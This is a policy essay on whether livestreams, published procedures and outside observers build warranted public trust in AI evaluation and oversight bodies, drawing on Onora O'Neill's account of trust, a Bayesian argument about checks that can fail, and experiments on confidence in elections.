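# Does Visible Transparency Build Warranted Public Trust in AI Oversight Institutions?

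## Warranted trust, visible transparency and the bodies that oversee AI

AI oversight bodies are government offices, nonprofits or private firms that check AI systems and the companies that build them. An AI evaluation body tests systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and reports the results. An incident review body investigates after an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, as air accident investigators do after a crash. Other bodies check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. Hardly anyone outside these organisations sees the work itself, so the public has to decide on other grounds how far to believe the results.

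One proposed remedy is visible transparency, meaning measures that let the public see an institution at work. The main ones are livestreams, published procedures, and outside observers who are allowed to watch and report what they see. Election offices have used all three for years, and there are three competing views of their effect. The first is that visibility reassures people, because those who can watch a careful procedure have less reason to suspect fraud. The second is that it increases suspicion, because hostile viewers can present ordinary confusion in the footage and paperwork as fraud. The third is that it matters little, because confidence depends mostly on other things, such as whether a voter's own side won.

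### Trust and trustworthiness

Trusting an institution means relying on it to do what it says it will do, without a guarantee. An institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and independent enough to do its job. Warranted trust rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if the institution stopped being trustworthy. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who trusts a testing institute because its website has a government crest may be right that it is trustworthy, but would still trust it after it had lost its independence.

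Public discussion of AI often treats more trust as the goal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence when AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for a government strategy that would, among other things, "maximise public trust" and so speed the adoption of AI. The committee added that trust would depend on how well Britain manages the risks, which could give the public a good reason to trust.

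The philosopher Onora O'Neill set out the best-known objection to this goal in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the published excerpts (O'Neill, 2002), begins from the point that no guarantee is complete. Auditors check the accounts, but somebody has to trust the auditors, and if others check the auditors, somebody has to trust them too. People therefore have to place trust, and they can place it badly. O'Neill argued that they should aim "not to place trust blindly, as small children do, but with good judgement". Her later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, gave the example of people who trusted the American financier Bernard Madoff too much and put their savings in his fraudulent fund.

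The lectures also give the opposite example of Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess who told the truth but whom nobody believed. Suppose a livestream raises public confidence in an evaluation body by ten percentage points. That is good if the body is trustworthy, like Cassandra, and harmful if it is untrustworthy, like Madoff. A survey would record the same ten points either way. This is why O'Neill puts trustworthiness first and calls trust "the response" to it in the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*.

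O'Neill doubted that openness helps people to judge well. Transparency removes secrecy, but she thought that deception is what damages trust. Doctors keep confidences without deceiving anybody, while an organisation can publish everything it has and still mislead. She also argued that openness can make things worse. Large amounts of unsorted material confuse readers who cannot assess it, and people who know that all their words will become public may "massage the truth", as head teachers and employers do when they write bland references. By the same reasoning, if an evaluation body published all its internal notes, its staff might soon stop writing anything informative in them.

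O'Neill wanted people to check claims actively, by tracing a particular claim to a particular source and being able to question that source or test its record. Few people can do this for specialised work, so she also proposed that institutions give an account of themselves to outsiders with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it". She called this arrangement intelligent accountability. Applied to AI, the proposal favours a few qualified observers over a camera feed that anyone can watch.

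Her case against transparency is weaker than her account of trust. She noted that public distrust had apparently grown in the same years as openness, and took this as a sign that openness had not worked. Yet in the same lectures she doubted that trust had fallen, because people who told pollsters they trusted less still drank tap water and asked for operations. If the decline is doubtful, it is poor evidence about what transparency does. The distinction between more trust and well-placed trust does not depend on that decline, but experiments are needed to show whether openness raises or lowers confidence.

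The remark about tap water is also a reason to read those experiments with caution. Someone who distrusts the water company can buy bottled water, so what people buy is evidence of whether they trust it. Nobody can opt out of an election result, or of the risks that an AI evaluation body is supposed to catch. In such cases, O'Neill pointed out, the only evidence of mistrust is what people say, and they can say it without giving anything up. Most research on confidence in elections consists of survey answers like these.

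### Why a check must be able to fail

A visible check can support warranted trust only if an institution that did not deserve trust would probably fail it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a citizen thinks it 70% likely that an evaluation body is sound. The body then undergoes some public check, which sound bodies pass 95% of the time. Write *q* for the share of unsound bodies that also pass. After a pass, the citizen should believe that the body is sound with probability

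(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *q*)

If unsound bodies pass 90% of the time, the probability that a body that passes is sound is 0.665 ÷ 0.935, or about 71%. The citizen started at 70%, so they have learned almost nothing from the check. If unsound bodies pass only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.665 ÷ 0.725, or about 92%.

| Share of unsound bodies that pass | Belief that the body is sound, after a pass | Belief that the body is sound, after a failure |
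|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 20% | 92% | 13% |

A livestream of staff at their screens probably belongs in the top row, since an incompetent team, or one controlled by a company, could produce the same footage. Having outsiders rerun a random sample of the tests and compare the results is a better candidate for the bottom row. As the right-hand column shows, a check that can raise belief to 92% can also lower it to 13%. O'Neill made the same point about auditing in her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, arguing that a good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness, and so give reasons for refusing trust.

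It also follows that the public cannot expect in advance that a real check will raise its trust on average. With the stronger check, the citizen should expect a pass 72.5% of the time and a failure 27.5% of the time, and the weighted average of the two resulting beliefs is 70%, the same as before the check. The body itself, however, may know whether it is sound. If it is, it can expect the stronger check to leave the citizen's belief at about 88% on average, compared with about 29% if it is unsound. With the weak check, the two averages are 70% and 69%. A sound institution therefore has good reason to ask for the stronger check, while an unsound one has good reason to offer a weak one, such as a tour.

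The numbers in the formula are the viewer's own estimates, which helps explain how visibility could increase suspicion even when everyone reasons well. A viewer might think that a dishonest body would rehearse and so pass 99% of the time, more often than an honest one. For that viewer, a flawless performance slightly lowers the probability that the body is sound, to 69%. An institution that wants its check to persuade such viewers has to convince them that the check could have exposed dishonesty.

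### Who oversees AI in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release. It is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of any legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how weak the present arrangement is. In September the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access was restored only after 17 days. The following month the British government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But in early December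 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, on the grounds that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now gives it a name that uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The center also relies on voluntary agreements, which cover Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

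The US center for AI safety is in poor condition. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The center still makes some of its work public, since NIST lists new practice guidance from it and work on Chinese models. But the change in reporting lines bears directly on the center's independence, and the public learned of it from two anonymous former officials.

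The American testing rules are also unpublished. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but did not release it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. That month ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its publication, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's own reviews. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

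In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

Private evaluators work by agreement with the companies. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and reviews companies' safety claims. This autumn Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that METR would have embedded assessors at their companies. These outside evaluators would have continuing access inside each company, on terms that the company negotiated.

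Three American states have laws on large AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents by set deadlines. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A federal board to review AI incidents is still only a proposal.

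The last group, outside auditors, has mostly yet to start work. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised outside audits. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditors the task of monitoring "model safety". Readers cannot tell from that phrase what result would count as a failure, which makes the promise hard to value by the previous section's test.

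### Elections as the comparison

AI oversight bodies are too new to have much of a record on public confidence, but election offices have one. They carry out a technical procedure that affects all citizens, though most never see it, and some people have strong motives to doubt the result. Election offices in many places have tried observers, livestreams and published procedures, and researchers have measured what happened to confidence, sometimes by assigning the information at random. Elections are a closer model for AI oversight than car safety, where American regulators crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News. Crash tests don't produce a losing side that claims the test was rigged. An AI evaluation could well face that accusation, either from companies that dislike a finding or from members of the public who think the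 companies bought it.

The comparison is imperfect in at least five ways, and each affects how far a finding about elections carries over.

Political parties that may lose an election want to watch it, so they recruit and train observers and send them at their own expense. These observers have every reason to report a real fault, so when they find nothing wrong, their report is informative in the way the Bayes example requires. AI evaluation has no such supply of observers. The groups behind the ARI letter plainly want to see more, but they have no standing right to be present at evaluations, and an evaluation body that wants adversarial observers will probably have to find and pay them.

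AI evaluations are harder for the public to check than ballot counts because they need expert judgement. Two honest teams counting the same paper ballots should reach nearly the same total, and a layman can follow how they did it. But an onlooker could watch an entire test of whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a weapon and still not know whether the test was good. Specialists call that extra help "uplift", and the methods for measuring it are not settled. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to the subject until 22 February 2027.

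Publishing a test can spoil it or spread hazards, whereas an election office loses nothing by publishing its counting rules. If an evaluation body publishes its questions, developers can train their models to answer them, and the next score will reflect only that training. O’Neill described a mild form of this problem in English schools, which had reason to choose whichever examination board set the easier papers. The risk of spreading hazards has no real equivalent in elections. The American center concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a complete record of a test in which a model gave useful help with any of these would give readers the same help.

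AI companies own the models that AISI tests and control access to them, as the 17 days in the autumn showed. AISI therefore cannot promise the public access that the companies have not granted, whereas an election office holds its own ballots and can show them to whomever the law allows. AISI also has a motive to stay on good terms with the companies. A published copy of the access agreement might reveal this, but a livestream of its laboratory would not. The AI Office is better placed because its powers come from statute.

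Finally, few members of the public follow the work of AI oversight bodies. Many voters have seen a sealed ballot box at a polling station, but very few people have read an AI evaluation report. Any effect of transparency on confidence in AI oversight will therefore come largely through journalists, campaigners and politicians who have looked at the material or say they have. O'Neill argued that openness is unlikely to increase trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess the information. An election office can hope to reach some of its doubters directly, but an AI evaluation body mostly has to persuade the people its doubters listen to.

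## How much public confidence depends on transparency

Studies find that, on average, openness slightly raises trust in government. Wang and Guan (2023), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.13. The abstract gives this figure in "points" without naming the scale. Meta-analyses of this kind commonly use one of two scales. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary.

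Miao and Zhu (2025), in *公共管理研究中的元分析方法*, a guide to meta-analysis in public administration, give the formula for turning a standardised difference *d* into a correlation *r*:

*r* = *d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4)

By this formula, a correlation of 0.13 equals a standardised difference of about 0.26. If half the residents of a town trust their council, and trust follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations would raise that share to about 55%, and an effect of 0.26 to about 60%. Either increase is modest, though a council might still find it worthwhile.

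Wang and Guan also found that the effect was weaker when people got the information by computer, and weaker when the information concerned how decisions are made. Both conditions apply to a livestreamed decision meeting. The effect did not rise in a straight line with the amount of transparency, or with its "colour", a term in this literature for how favourable the published information is.

### Why surveys make openness look better than it is

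Many surveys ask the same people how open their government is and how much they trust it. A cheerful person is likely to rate both higher than a gloomy person would, so the answers will be correlated even if openness has no effect on trust. Researchers call this common-source bias. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 20 took both measures from the same source. Only one of the 20 addressed this bias. Of the other 19, about 90% reported that transparency raised trust, and none reported that it lowered it.

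The remaining 27 studies are much less encouraging. Ten found a positive effect, eight a mixed one, six a negative one and three none. Results differed little by method. Of the 13 cross-sectional studies, which compare people or places at a single moment, five found a positive effect and three a negative one. The 14 experiments also included five positive results and three negative ones. So the more encouraging results come mainly from surveys that used one source for both measures, not from observational research in general.

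Cross-sectional studies also cannot separate cause from effect, as Grimmelikhuijsen pointed out in *Linking Transparency Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government*, because they survey people at only one moment. A distrusted government might publish its budget to win people over, which would make openness look harmful, while a popular government might publish because it has little to fear, which would make openness look helpful. Wang and Guan pooled studies from the same literature that Ripamonti reviewed, so their average may well be too high.

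### Transparency as a "hygiene factor"

Experiments avoid both problems because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University has run many of them. In his dissertation, *Transparency and trust* (2012), he concluded from three experiments that transparency is a "hygiene factor", a term from the psychology of work for something people resent when it is missing but hardly notice when it is there. Transparency did not raise trust, but trust could fall if people found the government less open than they had hoped.

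*The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2014) reports an experiment on local air pollution information with 570 members of a Dutch municipality's online panel. One group saw no website, a second saw four-year-old figures with no explanation, and a third saw figures at most an hour old with help in reading them. Both websites showed that the air was clean. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the poor website rated the municipality's competence lower than people who saw the good one, but neither group differed significantly from those who saw no website. This supports the claim that good transparency adds little. It is weaker evidence that poor transparency hurts, because if the poor website had been harmful, people who saw it should have given lower ratings than people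 who saw none.

Other experiments did find harm. Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, showed some people the full minutes of a local council, some a restricted version and some nothing, and those who saw more thought worse of the council. Perhaps people accept in general that councillors bicker and compromise, but still dislike reading about it. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, tested the more hopeful idea that people value the right to look even if they dislike what they find. In two American survey experiments, telling people about that right left their trust unchanged or slightly lower.

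In the experiment closest to AI oversight, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, 2019) gave 1,546 Dutch adults a short description of one of three regulators, the education inspectorate, the health care inspectorate or the financial markets authority. A control group read nothing more. The others read about a case in which the regulator first gave an offender a second chance and later punished it, and some also read how or why the regulator had decided on the punishment. Reading about the case raised trust in the education and health inspectorates, but not measurably in the financial regulator. Overall, explaining the decision raised trust no more than just reporting it, although giving reasons did raise trust further in the education inspectorate.

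This result favours openness more than the one on council minutes, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of openness from that of toughness. Respondents generally preferred the punishment to the second chance, so some may have trusted the regulator more because they approved of what it did. The failure with the financial regulator is also a warning for AI evaluation bodies. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues suggest that openness may do less to make people feel closer to an agency whose field is abstract and technical, and testing AI models is at least as abstract as financial supervision.

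### What moves confidence when procedures stay the same

Confidence swings much more after elections. The States United Democracy Center, an American group that works with state officials to protect elections, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed the same 1,222 people just before and just after the November 2026 midterms. The group's *Survey: After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats, whose party had won many offices, completely or fairly confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with slight confidence or none rose from 34% to 39%, while independents' confidence hardly changed.

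This is the winner effect, the rise in confidence among voters whose side has won. The center saw the same pattern among Republicans after Donald Trump's victory in 2024. Some of the Democrats' rise may instead have been relief at seeing less interference with the vote than they had feared. But election offices could not have become so much more competent or honest in three weeks, so most of the new confidence did not come from better evidence about them.

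Confidence also shifts with who holds power. *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (Associated Press, 2026) compared AP-NORC polls of registered voters from 2022 and October 2026. The share of Democrats with high confidence that votes would be counted accurately fell from 75% to 55%. The share rose from 26% to 38% among Republicans and was 34% among independents in both years. Trump had tried, so far unsuccessfully, to change voting procedures through executive orders and lawsuits. One Republican in Oklahoma felt better about the count because he thought election officials would be "running scared" of the president.

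Partisanship was only part of the reason Democrats lost confidence. Trump's administration had sued California officials and warned that election workers who processed ballots from noncitizens could face prosecution, which a voter could reasonably take into account. A poll cannot show how much of the 20-point fall was a sensible response to such events and how much was dislike of the president.

Measured confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Only 45% of voters in the AP-NORC poll had high confidence in the count, but in the same month *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.* (Hartig and Van Green, 2026) reported that most voters expected the midterms to be run well. Changes over time in the answers to one question are therefore a better guide to public confidence than the level in any single poll.

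Losing lowers confidence in elections, and so do the fraud allegations that losing politicians often make. Clark (2021), in *The Formation of Public Opinion Around Elections and Electoral Integrity*, separated these effects in two mock elections with about 1,500 people each. In the first, losing and an unfamiliar, more complicated ballot each lowered confidence by about 0.09 on a four-point scale. In the second, losing lowered it by 0.22, and a mock news article in which a lawyer from the respondent's own party attacked the counting software lowered it by 0.30. Clark ran the second experiment in December 2020, while Trump was disputing his defeat, which may have made people more sensitive to both losing and the article.

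Real accusations have a similar effect. For *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues surveyed 4,283 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterms. Some saw tweets unrelated to politics. Others saw four tweets in which leading Republicans alleged fraud, eight such tweets, or the first four with four fact-checks from news organisations. Four tweets lowered confidence by 0.15 standard deviations and eight by 0.17. Among Republicans, the eight tweets lowered it by 0.27.

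The fact-checks did not measurably repair the damage. Respondents who saw them were still 0.09 standard deviations less confident than those who had seen no accusations. This loss was slightly smaller than the loss without fact-checks, but the difference was only about half the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, so a small repair is possible. Among Republicans there was no sign of one, since four tweets lowered confidence by 0.18 standard deviations with or without the fact-checks.

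*Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans* (Lyons and Workman, 2022) tested whether a suspicious fact lowers confidence without an accusation. The study gave 2,111 people mock news articles. In some, an elected official noted that the number of voters who skipped the less prominent races on the ballot had fallen from 71,498 in 2004 to 550 in 2020, and wondered why. In others, the official added that someone had programmed the voting machines to favour the opposing party. The accusation lowered confidence among supporters of both parties, including people who tended not to believe it. The odd fact alone had no measurable effect, although Lyons and Workman warn that the hint was subtle and readers may have missed it. If the result holds, the main danger in publishing raw records is that a politician or campaigner will use an odd detail in them to support an accusation.

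The following table puts the main findings on one scale. The poll figures are rough conversions that assume a bell curve.

| Change | Group | Effect on trust or confidence, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| More transparency (Wang and Guan) | All respondents | +0.13 or +0.26 |
| Own party did well in the 2026 midterms (States United Democracy Center) | Democrats | +0.46 |
| Own party did badly in the 2026 midterms (States United Democracy Center) | Republicans | −0.13 |
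| 2022 to October 2026 (Associated Press) | Democratic voters | −0.55 |
| 2022 to October 2026 (Associated Press) | Republican voters | +0.34 |
| Four tweets alleging fraud (Berlinski and colleagues) | All respondents | −0.15 |
| Eight tweets alleging fraud (Berlinski and colleagues) | Republicans | −0.27 |

The two swings among Democrats were about two to four times as large as the average effect of transparency. If an AI evaluation body becomes more transparent and its approval rises by ten points in a year, it should first check whether the party in power has changed.

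### Whether transparency is beside the point

Although the average effect of openness looks small in the table, it is about as large as that of four tweets alleging fraud, which most people regard as a serious threat to confidence. People encounter accusations repeatedly and without effort, while hardly anyone looks for a published procedure. This difference in exposure is a distribution problem that an institution can do something about.

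Some people can also be easier to persuade than the average suggests. In the air pollution experiment, people who knew little about the subject and had little trust in government rated the municipality's concern for citizens at 3.44 out of 5 after seeing the good website, against 3.05 and 2.91 for similar people in the other two groups. The good website had no apparent effect on people who already knew a lot. An Irish experiment that Ripamonti describes found nearly the opposite. Detailed information about the government's handling of the pandemic raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among those who did not. The Dutch website gave good news on a fairly uncontroversial subject, which may explain the difference. AI oversight could resemble either case, and distrustful people will probably be harder to win over once AI has become a partisan issue.

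Independents may be another persuadable group. Their confidence barely changed in either set of polls, so they are not simply following the winning party. They could be waiting for better evidence, or they could be paying little attention to elections. Openness would help only with voters who are waiting for evidence.

A small average effect may even be a good sign. If people trust sound institutions more and unsound ones less after looking at them, the two responses will partly cancel out. Ripamonti's review contains some evidence of this. In Argentina, people who learned that their local government had missed its targets trusted it less than those who learned it had met them. In South Korea, bad news about a policy against identity theft lowered trust, while good news had no significant effect. In the Netherlands, people who read about poor environmental results had less trust than those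 who read about good ones. None of this proves that the trust was well placed, since a government can choose which results to publish, but people did respond to what they were told about performance, as warranted trust requires.

Openness may also improve an institution's conduct without changing anyone's opinion of it. Open Government Partnership's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018) pooled 56 studies and found that transparency reduces government corruption. The effect was small but statistically significant, and larger for published budgets and online information than for freedom of information laws. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 studies and found that transparency was more effective at improving public participation, financial management and the control of corruption than at improving trust. Corruption is hard to observe, and many studies measure it by asking people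 how corrupt they think a government is, so part of the measured effect may be a change in reputation rather than conduct. Still, an evaluation body's staff would plausibly check their work more carefully if they expected outsiders to repeat it.

A single institution has little reason to become transparent before others do. Writing in the Dutch economics magazine ESB, Grimmelikhuijsen noted signs that transparency raises general trust in government in the long run. In the short run, however, an organisation that opens up may have to publish bad news about itself and lose trust, while all the others share the later gain. He suggested national rules that require individual organisations to be open. AI evaluators face the same problem, since one that publishes its failed tests may look like the worst of the group if its rivals do not publish theirs.

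### Who could play the part of the parties

There is little polling on trust in AI overseers compared with the long record on elections. The Dutch regulators offer a rough guide to how people regard specialist overseers. Before the experiment began, 63% of respondents trusted the financial regulator to do its job well, but only 28% had a reasonably good idea of what it did, so at least a third trusted it without understanding its work. An AI evaluation body could likewise be trusted for years without having earned it. It could also lose that trust quickly, because people who do not know what it does would have little basis for rejecting an accusation against it.

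In elections, people who cannot check a count themselves can rely on their party to check it. To fill that role well in AI oversight, an organization would need the skill to find a fault, a reason to report it, and followers who would believe the report. An official arbiter probably could not fill this role in the United States. In the October AP-NORC poll, only 17% of voters were highly confident that the Supreme Court would handle a case about the midterms fairly.

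Rival AI companies have the technical skill to check an evaluator's tests, and each would like to expose one that was too easy on a competitor. But they share an interest in lenient testing, and few people would take their word for it. Campaign groups that want stricter control of AI, such as those behind the ARI letter, have a clear motive to report that an evaluator has been too lenient with the companies, while trade associations and free-market groups have a motive to report that the evaluator has exaggerated a danger. Unions and consumer organisations have large memberships but would probably have to hire technical experts. Legislators from both main parties would also need expert help, but they come closest to the election model because voters already take their lead from them.

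Some evidence supports using outsiders of this kind. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about how well public bodies perform tends to have a stronger effect when third parties provide it. Berlinski and colleagues suggested that Republicans might have been more willing to believe a correction from a Republican official or a conservative magazine, though they did not test this. An AI evaluation body would do best to choose at least two groups that disagree about AI and let both examine the same work. If one group considers the evaluator too lenient and another considers it too strict, but both find a test sound, each can vouch for the test to people who would not believe the other.

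## Publishing and explaining procedures

American election procedures are mostly public. State laws and office manuals describe how staff check signatures, test counting machines and store ballots, but hardly anyone reads them. *Building Trust in Elections* (Merivaki, 2026), a guide for election officials, notes that few voters pay close attention to how elections are run beyond their own experience of voting. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) cites a national survey in which only 15% of people said they knew about signature checks and 41% knew that officials test the machines for accuracy.

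Posting a procedure and explaining it are therefore different measures. Posting makes the full text available to anyone who looks for it, while explaining gives a short account to people who never would. Nearly all the evidence on public confidence is about explaining. In the same survey, 64% of respondents said knowing about signature checks would make them more confident, and 74% said this of machine tests. But people are poor judges of what would change their minds, so experiments are a better guide.

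### Experiments in which explanations raised trust

Gaudette and colleagues worked with election officials in Los Angeles County, Colorado, Georgia and Texas, and surveyed 8,338 people online just after the 2022 midterms. In the four partner areas, respondents watched either a short video about local safeguards or a car advertisement, then rated their trust in their own state's elections on a four-point scale. The official videos raised trust by an average of 0.12 points, with gains ranging from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. The average gain was about a fifth of the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans. Trust in other states' elections rose by only 0.04 points.

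Everyone in the survey also saw a video from Virginia, a video from Maricopa County in Arizona, or an insurance advertisement. This time trust in other states' elections rose about six times as much as trust in the respondent's own state. Members of both parties and independents responded about equally. Gains in trust matched the place shown, and Gaudette and colleagues see this as a sign that people were reacting to the information, because respondents who only wanted to please the researchers would have given higher ratings everywhere. But respondents who wanted to please could also have raised only the ratings they thought the researchers cared about, and someone who has just watched an official defend Texas elections can easily guess which answer about Texas the researchers hope for.

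In *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain. Stephen Richer, who used to run elections in Maricopa County, re-recorded in a studio, almost word for word, a television interview he had given about counting votes. In October 2024, 4,538 people watched either the original interview, the studio version or a car commercial. On a four-point scale, confidence in Maricopa's count was 0.27 points higher after either version of the interview than after the commercial. Both versions had almost no effect on trust in elections elsewhere.

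For *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) emailed registered voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms and recruited about 14,000 for an online survey. Half read that both parties oversee elections, so that neither can alter a result alone. This group first guessed who makes election decisions, with a chance of a $20 gift card for a right answer. The share who fully trusted the results was about five percentage points higher in this group than in the other half. However, about 12% of the group quit before finishing the survey, against less than 1% of the others. If those who left were mostly sceptics, the remaining respondents would look more trusting than the whole group was. A gain remained after a statistical correction that assumes the most unfavourable pattern of dropouts.

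Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues ran the most intensive test, reported in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. In the four days before the 2024 election, 871 conservative Republicans studied either about 24 short modules on election integrity or similar material on the three branches of government. The election modules debunked false claims from both parties. Both groups earned money for correct answers about what they had read. General belief in election integrity ended up 9.6 points higher on a 100-point scale in the election group than in the other group. Among people who had started below the midpoint, the difference was 14.7 points.

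Three of the four questions in that measure asked how often particular kinds of illegal voting occur, so some of the gain may be correct recall of the lessons rather than greater trust. But confidence in the coming 2024 election was also about half a standard deviation higher, even though the modules never covered that election.

All these people read the explanation in a survey. *Surfacing Electoral Processes* reports three field experiments run with California election offices, a setting closer to ordinary life. Voters received printed or emailed material designed to increase "operational transparency" by showing them how the offices work and protect the vote. The material consistently raised trust, often most among voters with no party preference. Trust rose together with voters' impressions that the office was open and that their own ballot had been counted. The experiments did not assign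 these impressions at random, so the impressions are a plausible but unproven explanation for the gain in trust.

### The Houston campaign and the one-week follow-up

Thad Kousser, who worked on several of the video studies, and his colleagues then tested a full advertising campaign on voters likely to be hard to persuade. They used a machine-learning model to find roughly 148,000 voters around Houston who were probably conservative and sceptical about how elections are run. The campaign ran from late September 2024 until the last days before the presidential election. It targeted about half of these voters, chosen at random, with online videos, text messages, cable television spots, display advertisements and postcards describing how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections.

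Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports poor results. Among about 6,400 voters surveyed a month after the campaign began, those who received the messages had no more general confidence than those who didn't, and the two groups held similar beliefs about how often non-citizens voted. Turnout, which the researchers measured for everyone, did not rise either. The campaign may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail.

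Even a video that raises trust may not do so for long. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people one of four things before the 2024 election: a security video from the US Election Assistance Commission, a video of Donald Trump alleging fraud, both videos in that order, or something unrelated. Trust rose after the security video and fell after Trump's. It also rose after the two together, so the security video still helped when a fraud claim immediately followed it. A week later, the researchers detected none of these effects. The drop caused by Trump's video had also faded, which suggests that a single accusation may be less damaging than the immediate results in the previous section imply. The published summary gives no sample size, so small effects could have lasted without being detected.

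### Why the results conflict

| Study | How people met the explanation | When trust was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudette and colleagues | Short video in a survey | Same session | +0.12 on a 4-point scale, own state |
| Boudreau and colleagues (Maricopa) | Roughly one-minute video in a survey | Same session | +0.27 on a 4-point scale, county shown |
| Cao and Athey | Message and prize quiz in a survey | Same session, with a later follow-up | +5 percentage points with full trust |
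| Stagnaro and colleagues | About 24 modules with paid quizzes | Same session, then two weeks later | +9.6, then +3.6 on a 100-point scale |
| Boudreau and colleagues (follow-up study) | One video in a survey | Same session, then one week later | A rise, then no detectable effect |
| *Surfacing Electoral Processes* | Print and email, with election offices | After delivery | A rise |
| Scimex (Houston) | Advertisements, texts and postcards | One month into the campaign | No rise on most measures |

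The most obvious difference is attention. In the four partner areas, 91% of Gaudette and colleagues' respondents could answer a question about the video they had just seen. Voters in Houston could skip the video, delete the text and throw away the postcard. With about 3,200 people in each half of the Houston survey, the researchers could reliably detect an average gain in trust of about 0.07 standard deviations or more. The Texas video had raised trust by 0.21 points, which is about 0.2 standard deviations if answers on the four-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point. If the Houston messages raised trust by as much as the video did among voters who took them in, then by a rough calculation about a third of the targeted voters would have had to take them in for the survey to detect the gain reliably. If only a tenth did, the average gain would have been 0.02 standard deviations,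 far too small to detect.

The Houston result therefore doesn't show whether the messages persuade the people who watch them. For an office deciding whether to pay for a campaign, that question matters less than the average effect, which was close to zero.

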